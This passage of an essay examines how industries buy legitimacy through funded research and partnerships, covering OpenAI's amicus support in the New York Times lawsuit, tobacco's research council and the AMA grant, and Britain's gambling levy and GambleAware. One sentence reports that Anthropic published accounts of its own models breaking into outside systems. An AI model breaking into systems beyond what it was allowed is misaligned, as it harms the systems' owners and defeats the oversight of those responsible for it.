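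OpenAI also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation had asked permission the day before to file a brief in support of neither side. It agreed that training was probably fair use, but argued that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably was not. OpenAI did quote Sag's brief, which also "supports neither party". Its selection therefore omitted the position most awkward for the company, that it could be right about training and wrong about search.

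Some of the filers have ties to OpenAI or to its industry, while others had taken the same side when OpenAI was not involved.

| Filer | Relevant interest or history | Likeliest reason for support |
|---|---|---|
| Khosla Ventures | Early investor in OpenAI | Financial |
| Gregory Leppert, library technology expert | Leads a Harvard project on training data that OpenAI and Microsoft have funded | Mixed |
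| Computer and Communications Industry Association, Business Software Alliance | Members include companies that train AI models | Industry interest |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge, two library associations, Authors Alliance | Backed Ross in 2025 | Principle |
| US government | AI policy, national security, competition | National interest |

The support for Ross is the best evidence that these groups act on principle. Ross had shut down in 2021, so it had no grants, software or prestige to offer anyone. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025) nonetheless supported it, and the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries and Public Knowledge joined that brief. Authors Alliance (2025), an organisation for authors who want their work to circulate widely, filed another. These groups have long wanted broad fair use because libraries,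 researchers and critics depend on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also supported the defendants in a different AI training case, in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). Sag has written about technologies that copy works to analyse them since 2009, before OpenAI existed.

Leppert is the supporter who comes closest to fitting the capture view. His project prepares public-domain books from Harvard's library for AI training, and OpenAI helped fund its launch. But someone who spends his career making library collections available as data could easily hold the same opinion without the grant. Showing that funding changed a filer's position would require finding a filer who opposed broad fair use before receiving the money.

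Disclosure rules would not necessarily reveal such a case. Sag's brief includes the customary statement that no party's lawyers wrote any of it and no party paid for it. That statement covers the brief itself but not a donation to the filer's employer three years earlier. Courts do take hidden funding seriously when someone finds it. In September OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed that they funded a key study. The court granted OpenAI's motion in October, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study, according to the company's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

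None of the news publishers that license articles to OpenAI appears on the list. They sell articles, so they stand to gain if the Times wins. OpenAI's payments did not win their support on the question that matters most to the company.

OpenAI does use its partners outside the courtroom. On its page about the lawsuit, it cites the Lenfest Institute, the American Journalism Project and more than 20 partner publications as evidence that it supports journalism. It also cites a programme for Ukrainian news publishers that it announced in September 2026, the month in which it asked the judge to rule in its favour. OpenAI accuses the Times of barely covering the California rulings and praises five other outlets for reporting them fully. Two of the five are The Wall Street Journal and the Guardian, whose owners OpenAI pays. OpenAI is presenting the Times as the exception in an industry that otherwise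 has good relations with it, which is a claim to moral legitimacy. The claim is irrelevant to the four fair use factors, but customers and politicians will also read the page.

Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case in Manhattan, dismissed some of the Times's claims in 2025 and more in August 2026, but had not ruled on fair use by early November. Whichever side loses on fair use will almost certainly appeal to the Second Circuit, where the Texaco and Dorling Kindersley decisions will matter more than the California rulings.

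### Lawsuits over harm

Legal endogeneity is less likely to operate in copyright cases than in negligence cases, because liability for copyright infringement does not depend on whether the defendant was careful. If a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself and the developer is sued for negligence, the court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and the developer can cite its safety tests, outside evaluators and agreements with government institutes as evidence.

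A judge might accept a government testing agreement as a sign of care, as the capture view predicts, even though testing a model for help with biological weapons is not evidence that it is safe for a depressed teenager. Edelman and colleagues' findings suggest that this is most likely when the plaintiff is weak and the product is hard to understand, as in many of these cases.

Under an old principle of American law, a whole industry may fall short of reasonable care, which weighs against such deference. In 1932 the Second Circuit held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have warned them, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. By the same logic, a developer that runs the same voluntary tests as its competitors has shown only that it follows industry custom.

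A lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, shows that a tie to an AI developer can also expose the partner to legal claims. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with one of the chatbots sued the company and also Google, which had close technical and financial links to it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly helped its maker. The judge was ruling on the mother's allegations, before any trial of the facts, and Google was a commercial associate rather than an independent institution vouching for the product. But the link with Google did not make Character.AI look more careful in court, and it gave the mother a second, much richer defendant. Universities and publishers may want to consider that risk before they agree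 to help design a chatbot.

Partnerships can also become evidence of what a company knew or intended. Judge Lin used Anthropic's record of cooperation to show what officials had thought of it before their dispute, and an American judge in a racketeering case treated the tobacco companies' joint research bodies as part of the fraud. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents, so if a developer's emails described a university agreement as a way to reassure parents, a jury would read those emails alongside the press release.

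## Tobacco companies and their research bodies

A judge treated the tobacco companies' joint research bodies as part of a fraud more than fifty years after the arrangement began. The European Environment Agency notes that lawsuits opened the companies' files, so outsiders can see the arrangement's inner workings in a way they can't for most industries. Tobacco is therefore the best evidence of what an industry can intend when it pays respected people to do research, but it may not be typical.

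### The research council

In the early 1950s, studies linked smoking to lung cancer and cigarette sales fell. The heads of the biggest American tobacco companies consulted John Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because research money could keep doubts about the link alive. On 4 January 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It reached an estimated 43 million readers, according to *TIRC Announced*, a document from the industry's archives that cites papers filed in a 1995 lawsuit. In the advertisement, the companies called the case against smoking a theory, promised to cooperate with the people who protect public health, and announced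 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

The council's first scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Harmon McAllister, a biochemist who had never worked for a tobacco company, held the same post from 1991. In *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, he testified that a scientific advisory board rated grant applications and that the director, on the board's advice, decided which to fund and how much to give. The tobacco companies' lawyers, who submitted his testimony, also asked him about board members from the National Cancer Institute and about council-funded papers that linked smoking with disease. To a university scientist applying for money, the council would have looked much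 like a research charity.

The council said in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that most of the money went to work unrelated to the effects of smoking on health. Even a board that judges every application fairly can help its funders if the work it supports is unlikely to embarrass them.

*When Researchers Accept Funding From the Tobacco Industry* retells a joke that Gordon Sato, an adviser to the council, used to defend its funding. A scientist assures his dean that he has a machine in his basement that turns dirty money into clean money. Sato meant that how researchers use money matters more than where it comes from. That is a reasonable defence of the research, much of which was good, but a weaker defence of sitting on the board, since the companies wanted the board's respectability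 as well as its judgement.

The council also paid for "special projects", which its advisory board did not screen. According to SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, a wiki page that reproduces numbered findings from a legal document, the chief lawyers of six companies directed this work with outside law firms, for possible use in lawsuits. The companies could also read the scientists' papers before journals or regulators received them. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used leaked company documents to trace how lawyers helped select outside research and how the industry used the results to influence policy.

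The University of Minnesota did millions of dollars' worth of studies for the council from 1956, according to the Minnesota Daily, a student newspaper. The university worked with the council's scientific board, while critics accused the industry's lawyers of controlling a second, informal board. The university's studies could have been proper and still have helped the lawyers, because work done through either board carried the council's name.

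### The American Medical Association

In September 1959 Little wrote to the president of the R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company about paying for research through the American Medical Association (AMA), the main organisation of US doctors. He complained that the AMA had no committee fit to receive the money. Solberg (1997), in *The Conspiracy Theory and Tobacco Litigation*, quotes the letter from industry files. Solberg worked for Doctors Ought to Care, an anti-smoking group, and thinks the AMA should have been a defendant in the tobacco lawsuits.

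In December 1963 the AMA created such a committee. The AMA's delegates voted for long-term research into smoking without taking a position on the existing evidence, and its trustees provided $500,000. Senator Maurine Neuberger of Oregon said the decision could hardly have suited the industry better, according to *AMA Will Undertake Smoking Health Study* (1963), a report in the trade paper *Tobacco*. On 11 January 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, concluded that smoking was a health hazard. Four weeks later the AMA announced that six cigarette companies had offered it $10 million over five years.

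Tobacco's *Cigarette Producers Donate $10 Million to AMA Research* (1964) reported that the offer was about ten times the yearly budget of the industry's own research committee. The AMA said it had accepted the money with no conditions attached. Three of the five scientists in charge of the money had just served on the Surgeon General's committee, so the industry was funding some of the people who had found against it. The American Cancer Society said it was pleased about the grant but repeated that smoking causes lung cancer.

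The Federal Trade Commission was then proposing to require health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. On 28 February 1964 the AMA's executive vice president, F. J. L. Blasingame, wrote to the commission that warnings were unlikely to do much good, because the hazards of excessive smoking were already "common knowledge". The Cry Wolf Project, which collects old arguments against regulation, quotes the letter as given in Richard Kluger's history of the industry and adds that it came soon after the grant. Nneji noted in a law review article of the late 1980s that cigarette makers used the same "common knowledge" argument against smokers who sued them. The argument was also hard to reconcile with the AMA's decision to spend years finding out whether smoking caused disease.

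The timing alone doesn't show that the money influenced the AMA, although three weeks between a grant and a helpful letter looks bad. The AMA had been reluctant to blame cigarettes for years. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *AMA Takes No Stand Against Smoking* lists a December 1959 editorial in which the AMA's journal called the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer insufficient. Neuberger's complaint also came before the offer. The Royal College of Physicians in London had blamed smoking for lung cancer in 1962, so the AMA was already behind other medical bodies when the money arrived.

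The AMA also had a political motive. In 1964 it was fighting Medicare, the proposed federal health insurance for older people, with the support of many congressmen from tobacco-growing states. Solberg's main evidence for this motive is a 1971 memo by an official of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body. According to the memo, Ernest Howard, by then the AMA's executive vice president, called the research programme "a great liability" but was anxious not to upset those congressmen, whose support the AMA needed urgently. Solberg connects this to Medicare, but Medicare had been law since 1965, so Howard must have wanted their help with something else. The memo is second-hand, and it suggests that the AMA valued its political allies more than the grant.

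It is also unclear whether the letter affected the outcome. According to EBSCO, the companies had prepared their own campaign to have Congress, rather than the commission, decide on warnings. The commission issued its rule in June 1964 but agreed to wait for Congress, which passed a milder warning for packets only the following year.

The AMA's later behaviour is stronger evidence of influence. In August 1968 a member of its staff suggested wording for a Tobacco Institute publication called "The Cigarette Controversy", which said that the actual causes of emphysema, heart disease and cancer remained obscure. He also enclosed confidential proofs of a coming editorial in the AMA's journal, which the association would have had no need to share if it had no obligations to the industry. The editorial said that nothing learned since 1964 would substantially change the association's view. Two former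 members of the Surgeon General's committee had already objected to similar language that June, because readers might take it to mean that science had found no causal link.

The companies added $8 million in 1968, bringing the total to $18 million. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *After 14 Years, AMA Admits the Surgeon General Was Right After All*, 247 of the 795 grants, or 31%, went to members of the AMA's committee or their institutions. The companies' research directors complained in 1970 that no more than half of the work was relevant to smoking. Solberg argues that the programme was still useful to the industry, which could cite it as proof that doctors had not settled the question. The funding ended in 1973, and both sides agreed not to make a formal statement about it.

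### Reviews of passive smoking

We can't tell from one organisation's history whether money shaped its opinions or it already held them. Comparing many authors gives better evidence. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 articles, published between 1980 and 1995, that reviewed the evidence. Trained assessors who didn't know who had written the articles scored their quality. Barnes and Bero then recorded whether each article had an author who had taken tobacco industry money or joined in activities the industry sponsored.

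| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the tobacco industry | 29 (94%) | 2 | 31 |
| No known tie | 10 (13%) | 65 | 75 |

Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the 75 by other authors. The odds of that conclusion were about 94 times as high for authors with ties. After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero put the odds ratio at 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide because only two reviews by authors with ties reached the other conclusion, but even 16.4 is a large ratio. None of the other factors predicted the conclusion, so peer review did not remove the difference.

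The study can't show whether money changed the authors' views or whether the industry picked authors who already agreed with it. Both probably happened. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* documents a case of the first kind. Philip Morris commissioned a review of the causes of cot death, and the first draft listed exposure to smoke after birth as an independent risk. After the company commented on the draft, the published version called that risk less well established. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, three quarters of the 106 review articles did not disclose who had paid for them, so most readers had little reason to suspect a problem.

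### Forty years of lawsuits

Smokers and their families sued the companies in two waves, from 1954 to 1973 and from 1983 to 1992, and nearly always lost. Solberg reports that, according to legal experts, jurors held smokers responsible for their own habit. Jurors who believed that could side with the companies without admiring them, so the verdicts are weak evidence of whether the research bodies helped. The companies certainly hoped they would. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had funded, as Abdalla and Abdalla recount.

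A suit filed in New York in 1964 accused the council and Hill's firm of conspiring with Philip Morris, but the plaintiffs' lawyers lacked the documents to prove it. In the mid-1990s, former employees leaked company papers that gave lawyers more evidence, and states began suing to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Jurors were unlikely to blame the plaintiff for smoking when the plaintiff was a state. In 1998 the companies settled with 46 states for more than $200 billion over 25 years. The settlement also dissolved the council, the Tobacco Institute and a third body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

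The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote with the Mafia in mind. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the companies had run a joint scheme to deceive the public about smoking, and that the research bodies had been part of it. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* forbids the companies to recreate "the form or function" of the three bodies. It also required them to publish corrections on subjects such as addiction and passive smoking, and to keep their internal documents online until 2016.

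The D.C. Circuit (2009) upheld most of this but ordered Kessler to dismiss the trade organisations from the case because, Courthouse News explained, they did not make or sell cigarettes. The courts therefore treated the research council as an instrument of the companies' fraud but did not ultimately hold it liable. The ruling also kept the government from recovering the companies' past profits. The Department of Justice (2006) had already said it was disappointed not to get every remedy it wanted.

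Lawyers had shown jurors the list of grants as a sign of responsibility, but it later became evidence of deceit. This was a harsher form of the penalty that admired employers face when a jury finds against them. The reversal took more than forty years and depended on documents that the companies had fought to keep secret.

### Keeping the industry out of public policy

Industry-funded researchers also tried to influence regulators. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006), in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, examined a smoke exposure study that the companies used from 1996 to argue against workplace smoking bans. They concluded from internal documents that the industry had set out to produce data showing low exposure in workplaces. In Southeast Asia, the companies paid consultants through a Washington law firm and encouraged them to gain credibility by seeking research work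 from the governments the industry wanted to persuade, according to *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia*.

Companies could also gain standing by being consulted. When the US Food and Drug Administration commissioned an expert report on less harmful tobacco products, published in 2001, Philip Morris asked the committee to hear its views, citing Canadian panels that had included industry scientists. The committee agreed because it wanted to hear from everyone concerned. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* argues that this made public health experts and the industry look like two legitimate sides in need of a mediator. Novotny (2013), in *Irreconcilable Conflict*, notes that the report was later part of the background when officials considered how the agency should regulate tobacco.

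Medical institutions had begun to refuse tobacco money by then. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported that in July 1995 the AMA's journal urged medical schools to turn down tobacco funding to avoid giving the companies "an appearance of credibility". The AMA itself had lent the companies credibility for nine years.

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, turned this refusal into a duty for governments. Article 5.3 requires member countries to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines for applying it, adopted in 2008, start from the premise that the industry's interests and public health conflict irreconcilably. They recommend that officials meet companies only when regulation requires it, and in public where possible. They also recommend that governments not form partnerships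 with the industry, take its money for health programmes, or accept its voluntary codes in place of binding rules.

In September 2017, Philip Morris International pledged about $1 billion over twelve years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation said that it would choose its research independently. Its president, Derek Yach, had helped to develop the tobacco control treaty as an official of the World Health Organization (WHO). Within weeks, the WHO announced that it would not work with the foundation and advised governments not to do so either. Early in 2018, the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health said that they would not take the foundation's money, without waiting to see whether individual grants were sound. These refusals may have prevented some useful research on giving up smoking, but after the history of the industry-funded Council for Tobacco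 Research, few people in public health wanted to test another promise of independence.

The treaty works only where governments want it to. Japan has joined, but its Smoking Research Foundation was still awarding Japan Tobacco's money to researchers in 2018, according to *An analysis of research grants allocated to researchers* (Shiga, Nakagawasai and colleagues, 2024). The foundation was created in 1986, when the state tobacco monopoly became Japan Tobacco, and the Japanese government owns about a third of the company. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

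### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like tobacco companies, AI developers fund academics who study their industry and cite trusted partners in their own defense. OpenAI's page about the New York Times lawsuit serves much the same purpose as the list of universities in the Mississippi courtroom. The similarity is limited to their methods, which respectable companies in many industries also use.

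Solberg cites documents showing that some tobacco executives regarded their products as a risk for cancer and heart disease as early as 1963, while the industry told the public for decades that the question was open. By contrast, leaders of AI companies have warned publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, and Anthropic has published accounts of its own models breaking into outside systems. AI developers do hold some evidence back, as METR found when it compared Anthropic's public and private estimates of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic had let METR see the private estimate, whereas the tobacco companies' internal documents came out through court orders or leaks.

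Cigarettes also differ from AI in having almost no benefits to offset their harm, so a health ministry loses little by refusing to deal with tobacco companies. A government that refused all dealings with AI developers would lose access to models before release, when its testers have been most useful. The premise of Article 5.3 therefore doesn't fit AI, but some of its rules could still be useful, especially publishing officials' meetings with companies and refusing to accept voluntary commitments as a substitute for law.

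Barnes and Bero's method would suit subjects on which a developer's interests resemble those of a cigarette company in 1954, such as whether chatbots damage teenagers' mental health or weaken students' reasoning. Researchers could collect every review of the evidence on chatbots and learning, have people who don't know the authors' names classify the conclusions, and check which authors had taken money or computing credits from developers. An odds ratio near 1 would be reassuring, but one even a tenth as large as Barnes and Bero's would be a good reason for universities to stop taking developers' money for such research.

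## Gambling companies, charities, universities and broadcasters

British gambling companies began paying for research and treatment because a government review had asked them to, whereas the tobacco companies had set up their research council on their own initiative. In 2001 the Budd Report on gambling law recommended a trust to fund this work, with voluntary money from the industry if possible and a compulsory levy if not. The industry founded the trust in 2002. After several name changes it became GambleAware, whose network of services came to provide most of the treatment for gambling problems in Great Britain. The Gambling Act 2005 let ministers impose the compulsory levy, which they first did in 2025.

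### How the industry twice avoided a levy

In October 2008 the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, reported that the voluntary system was not working effectively. It could not get operators to agree to a better one, so it told ministers to prepare a levy for April 2009. Its *Draft Impact Assessment of Gambling Levy 2009* (2008) estimated that the levy would raise about £5 million a year, when the industry had promised at least £3 million. It also noted that companies would "lose the ability to demonstrate their commitment to social responsibility" by giving voluntarily. The Commission could not estimate the monetary value of this "goodwill". In Suchman's terms the goodwill is moral legitimacy, and a company earns little of it by paying a compulsory charge.

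In January 2009 the sports minister, Gerry Sutcliffe, published plans for the levy and warned the industry that "time has almost run out" to offer something better, according to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's press release *Government moves to secure funding to tackle problem gambling* (2009). In June he dropped the plans because the industry had assured him of at least £5 million a year for three years, and announced that "we will not need to introduce a statutory levy" (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2009). He told Leisure Opportunities that he would not give the industry a second chance (*New voluntary system introduced to fund problem gambling treatment*).

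By January 2014 Sutcliffe had left office and become an unpaid trustee of the charity. He told the House of Commons that he was one of its five independent trustees and that another five came from the industry, according to Hansard's *Fixed Odds Betting Terminals* (2014). Nothing suggests that he expected the post when he dropped the levy, but the charity's critics were unlikely to see him as a neutral judge of a system he had chosen.

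The voluntary money came mostly from a few large firms. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling, which advised the regulator, reported in *Advice to the Gambling Commission on a statutory levy* that only 64% of licensed operators contributed in 2018–19. GambleAware received £9.6 million that year against a target of £10 million, or 0.1% of gross gambling yield (the money gambled minus the winnings paid out). The following year ten companies gave 63% of the total, and the median donation was £250. Labour's Tom Watson told the Commons that two firms sponsoring the leading football clubs Everton and Newcastle had given £50 each, and another company £1.

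Watson was responding to the industry's next offer, made on 2 July 2019. William Hill, Bet365, Flutter, Sky Betting & Gaming and the owner of Ladbrokes promised to raise their contributions tenfold, to 1% of yield, over four years. They also promised £100 million for treatment. The culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, accepted. He argued that a levy would take between a year and eighteen months to introduce and would raise the same 1%, so voluntary contributions would help problem gamblers sooner (Hansard, 2019). Ronnie Cowan, a Scottish National Party MP, called the offer "a bribe" that "takes the heat off". According to Watson, the health secretary, the head of the National Health Service (NHS) and the Gambling Commission already supported a levy. Wright thought the companies had acted because of pressure from MPs and ministers, and he kept the option of a levy open.

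### GambleAware and its critics

For *Fair Game*, a 2014 report on how researchers produce gambling studies and who uses them, Rebecca Cassidy and two fellow anthropologists at Goldsmiths, University of London, interviewed 109 people, including academics, regulators, treatment providers and people from the industry. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the European Union's record of the project, researchers said that industry-funded academics dominated the field, that companies gave data only to academics they trusted, who stuck to "safe" topics, and that journals and conferences had no consistent rules for declaring funding. In *Fair game?*, Cassidy (2014) compared these problems with those in tobacco and alcohol research and called for reform. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, the Australian academics Livingstone, Markham and Young (2014) wrote more bluntly of a "cadre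 of gambling researchers who help legitimise" the industry.

Interviews can show what people in a field believe about it, but not whether funded studies reach conclusions more favorable to the funder, as Barnes and Bero's count of passive smoking reviews could. Companies might also share data with certain academics because those academics handle it competently. Still, if companies mostly supplied data for studies of problem gamblers, researchers would learn much more about gamblers' weaknesses than about the design of the games, even if every study were honest.

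The voluntary system also let the companies choose who received their money. They had promised the £100 million for treatment to a committee under Lord Chadlington. In June 2020 their trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, announced that the money would go to GambleAware instead, and some weeks later it said the committee would get £100,000. GambleAware may well have been the better recipient, since it already ran a national network, but the episode showed that the companies were in control, as critics had said. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling cited it as evidence that a voluntary system could not seem independent.

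GambleAware replied in a report on its own history (GambleAware, 2026) that it took the companies' money but never acted on their requests about how to spend it and did not report to them. Its board had no industry members from 2018. It published its income every quarter, and in 2022 it set up a council of people harmed by gambling. It also campaigned for the levy that would end its main role, which is the best evidence in its favour because charities captured by an industry don't usually do that.

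In 2022 NHS England stopped accepting about £1.2 million a year for its specialist clinics from the charity GambleAware because of concerns about its gambling industry funding. In March 2024 the campaigner Will Prochaska and Annie Ashton, whose husband had killed himself because of gambling, complained to the Charity Commission. They argued that industry funding had led GambleAware to describe the problem as the industry does, according to the Good Law Project's *Charity Commission opens investigation into GambleAware* (2024). The commission closed the case in July, satisfied with the steps the charity had taken to protect its independence, according to Civil Society's *Charity regulator assured of GambleAware’s independence and closes case* (2024). In a passage that GambleAware quotes, the commission also concluded that relying on industry funding did not affect the charity's decisions.

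That finding answers an accusation of interference better than it answers the complaint about framing. A charity can make its own decisions and still prefer campaigns that urge gamblers to be careful over campaigns for stricter rules on the games. But GambleAware did push for tougher advertising rules, and it treated gambling harm as a public health problem rather than a personal failing, so the complaint seems overstated for its last years. By then, though, the charity's reputation mattered more than its conduct, and GambleAware acknowledges that the criticism made it hard to find a role in the new system. The companies had hoped to improve their reputation by funding a respected charity, but their money damaged the charity's reputation.

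### The levy that replaced donations

The levy took effect on 6 April 2025. The government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy* (2025), sets these rates:

| Licence | Share of the previous year's gross gambling yield |
|---|---|
| Online operators, gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos, betting shops | 0.5% |
| On-course bookmakers, adult gaming centres, bingo halls | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, gaming machine makers | 0.1% |

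Charity and council lotteries pay 0.1% of what they keep after prizes and good causes, and the National Lottery is exempt. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than twice the £53 million that operators gave voluntarily in 2022–23. About 83% came from online licence holders, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025). The largest online firms had already promised 1%, so their rate hardly changed. Smaller firms can no longer give only £1, and an operator that doesn't pay can lose its licence, according to the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025).

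Gambling companies still provide the money, but they no longer decide how much to give or who gets it. Half the levy pays for treatment through the NHS and the Scottish and Welsh governments, 30% goes to prevention and 20% goes to research. UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder, oversees most of the research money. Some of the first prevention grants in England went to GamCare and YGAM in April 2026 (SBC News, 2026). Both charities had shared a £10 million education programme that the industry paid for. Many of the same people will therefore be doing the work, so the levy is a fair test of whether control of the money matters more than its source.

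### Did the voluntary money delay the levy?

The industry offered to pay more on three occasions when a levy looked likely.

| Years | Industry's offer | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | £5 million a year for three years | Dropped a levy planned for that year |
| 2019 | 1% of yield from five large operators within four years | Accepted, and kept a levy in reserve |
| 2020–23 | 1% from online firms and 0.4% from casinos, from a trade body covering 90% of the industry | Refused, and proposed a levy |

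The evidence that the companies' promises delayed a levy is strongest for 2009. The government had published a draft levy with a date and a yield, but the minister dropped it, citing the companies' promise, and no levy came for another sixteen years. The link is weaker for 2019, when there was no draft levy to drop. Even so, by Wright's slower estimate, ministers could have had a levy in place by April 2021 if they had started that summer. The levy came four years later, a year after the companies' pledge had run out.

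On the other reading, voluntary payments came first, as the Budd Report had intended, and ministers turned to the levy as a fallback when the payments proved inadequate. That reasonably describes the design. The 2009 promise also matched the £5 million that the levy would have raised, so dropping the levy lost little money at first. But the three-year promise ended in 2012 without a levy following, which suggests that ministers did not much want one. The pandemic and several changes of minister also slowed progress after 2019.

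The dates better fit the view that the payments delayed a levy, at least for 2009 and probably for 2019, though the payments explain only part of the sixteen-year delay. Delay also cost more as gambling moved online. DCMS's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy* (2023) estimated that a levy would raise £90 million to £100 million a year, about £40 million more than operators were then giving. Political pressure also affected the payments, since the companies made their largest offers when ministers or MPs were threatening them with a levy.

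The government refused the industry's offer in 2023 because of who would control the funding, not how much it would raise. It proposed rates of 1% for online firms and 0.4% for casinos, the same rates the industry had just offered to pay voluntarily. DCMS explained that enough money was not the only requirement and that it wanted to put the independence of the funding "beyond absolute doubt", which voluntary payments could not do.

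### An American research charity

American casino companies founded the National Center for Responsible Gaming in 1996 to pay for research on gambling disorders. Industry executives sat on its board but took no part in grant decisions. Independent scientists scored the applications in a process modelled on that of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. From 2000 the center also funded an institute at Harvard Medical School, which linked it to a famous university.

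Tobacco's research council had a scientific board too, and the companies' lawyers bypassed it with projects of their own. Nobody has shown that casino companies did the same, but no lawsuit has forced them to open their files. Peer review protects the choice between applications, but the charity chooses which subjects it invites people to study. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll argued in *Addiction by Design* (2012) that industry-funded research tended to look for the problem in the gambler rather than in the slot machine. Cassidy's interviewees said much the same about Britain.

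### Sportsbooks on campus

After the Supreme Court let states legalise sports betting in 2018, betting companies began paying universities for access to their fans. *The New York Times* reported in November 2022 that the University of Colorado Boulder had accepted $1.6 million from the betting company PointsBet in 2020. The university also got $30 whenever someone signed up with its promotional code and placed a bet. Michigan State University's agreement with Caesars was worth $8.4 million over five years. Most states forbid sports betting under 21, so many students at both universities were too young to bet legally.

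The $30 payment gave Colorado a direct interest in how many people gambled, a stronger conflict than any in the published terms of universities' agreements with AI developers. After the newspaper's report, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked more than 65 colleges about their ties to betting companies. Soon afterwards, on 28 March 2023, the American Gaming Association, the industry's lobby, banned college partnerships that promote sports betting. Its new code also barred payments to college athletes for the use of their names and stopped companies from calling promotional bets "risk-free" (Parry, 2023, *The U.S. gambling industry bans marketing partnerships with colleges*).

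The code still allows sportsbooks to advertise to alumni networks and to work with colleges on responsible gambling and awareness of problem gambling, according to Indian Gaming's *AGA Updates Responsible Marketing Code for Sports Wagering* (2023). The industry therefore gave up the deals that brought it customers on campus and most embarrassed its partners, but kept the kind that mainly brings goodwill.

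Voluntary rules can also become official ones. In slides for Indiana officials, the American Gaming Association (2023) pointed out that regulators in several states had written its marketing code into their advertising standards. Edelman described a similar process in employment law, where judges rather than regulators adopted companies' rules. The regulators' adoption of the code made it enforceable, but also let the industry write the first draft of the standards. Political pressure continued despite the code, and in 2024 Blumenthal co-sponsored a bill for federal limits on betting advertisements.

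### ESPN Bet

In August 2023 Penn Entertainment, a casino company, agreed to pay the sports broadcaster ESPN $150 million a year for ten years, plus rights to buy Penn shares. In return, Penn could call its sportsbook ESPN Bet, and ESPN would promote it. Smith (2023), in *ESPN plunges into sports betting*, noted that the agreement fit poorly with the family-friendly image of Disney, ESPN's owner. Unlike a newspaper that licenses its articles, ESPN put its own name on the product.

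ESPN and Penn ended their partnership on 1 December 2025, less than two and a half years after announcing it. ESPN said it had brought Penn more than 2.9 million new users, according to Barrett Media's *ESPN, PENN Entertainment End ESPN BET Partnership Effective December 1* (2025). At $150 million a year, Penn would have paid nearly $350 million in cash by then, or about $120 per new user. Penn's chief executive said both companies had expected to compete for a place among the market leaders, according to Sportcal. ESPN signed with DraftKings, a much bigger sportsbook, at the same time.

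ESPN's trusted name persuaded millions of people to try Penn's product, but too few preferred it to its rivals. ESPN gave Penn attention and familiarity, which produce comprehensibility and a little pragmatic legitimacy. But ESPN could move its name to a competitor within a day, which supports the institutional school's view that a company cannot own legitimacy.

### Problem gamblers in court

Gambling companies run their own responsible-gambling programmes, including self-exclusion, in which a customer asks a company to refuse his bets. Graham Calvert asked William Hill to exclude him, but the company failed to do so. He lost about £2 million in the second half of 2006, according to *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*, a note on the case by the law firm Olswang.

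In March 2008 the High Court in London decided that bookmakers owe problem gamblers no general duty to protect them from losses. According to the case summary *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*, the judge was not persuaded that William Hill had taken on such a duty merely by having a social responsibility policy. But the company had agreed to exclude one customer, Calvert, so it had to take reasonable care to do so, and it had not. Calvert still got nothing, because the judge thought he would have ruined himself anyway. The Court of Appeal agreed that December. It held that the company had undertaken only to refuse his telephone bets, and that he would probably have placed ruinous bets with other bookmakers, according to the Inner Temple Library's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008).

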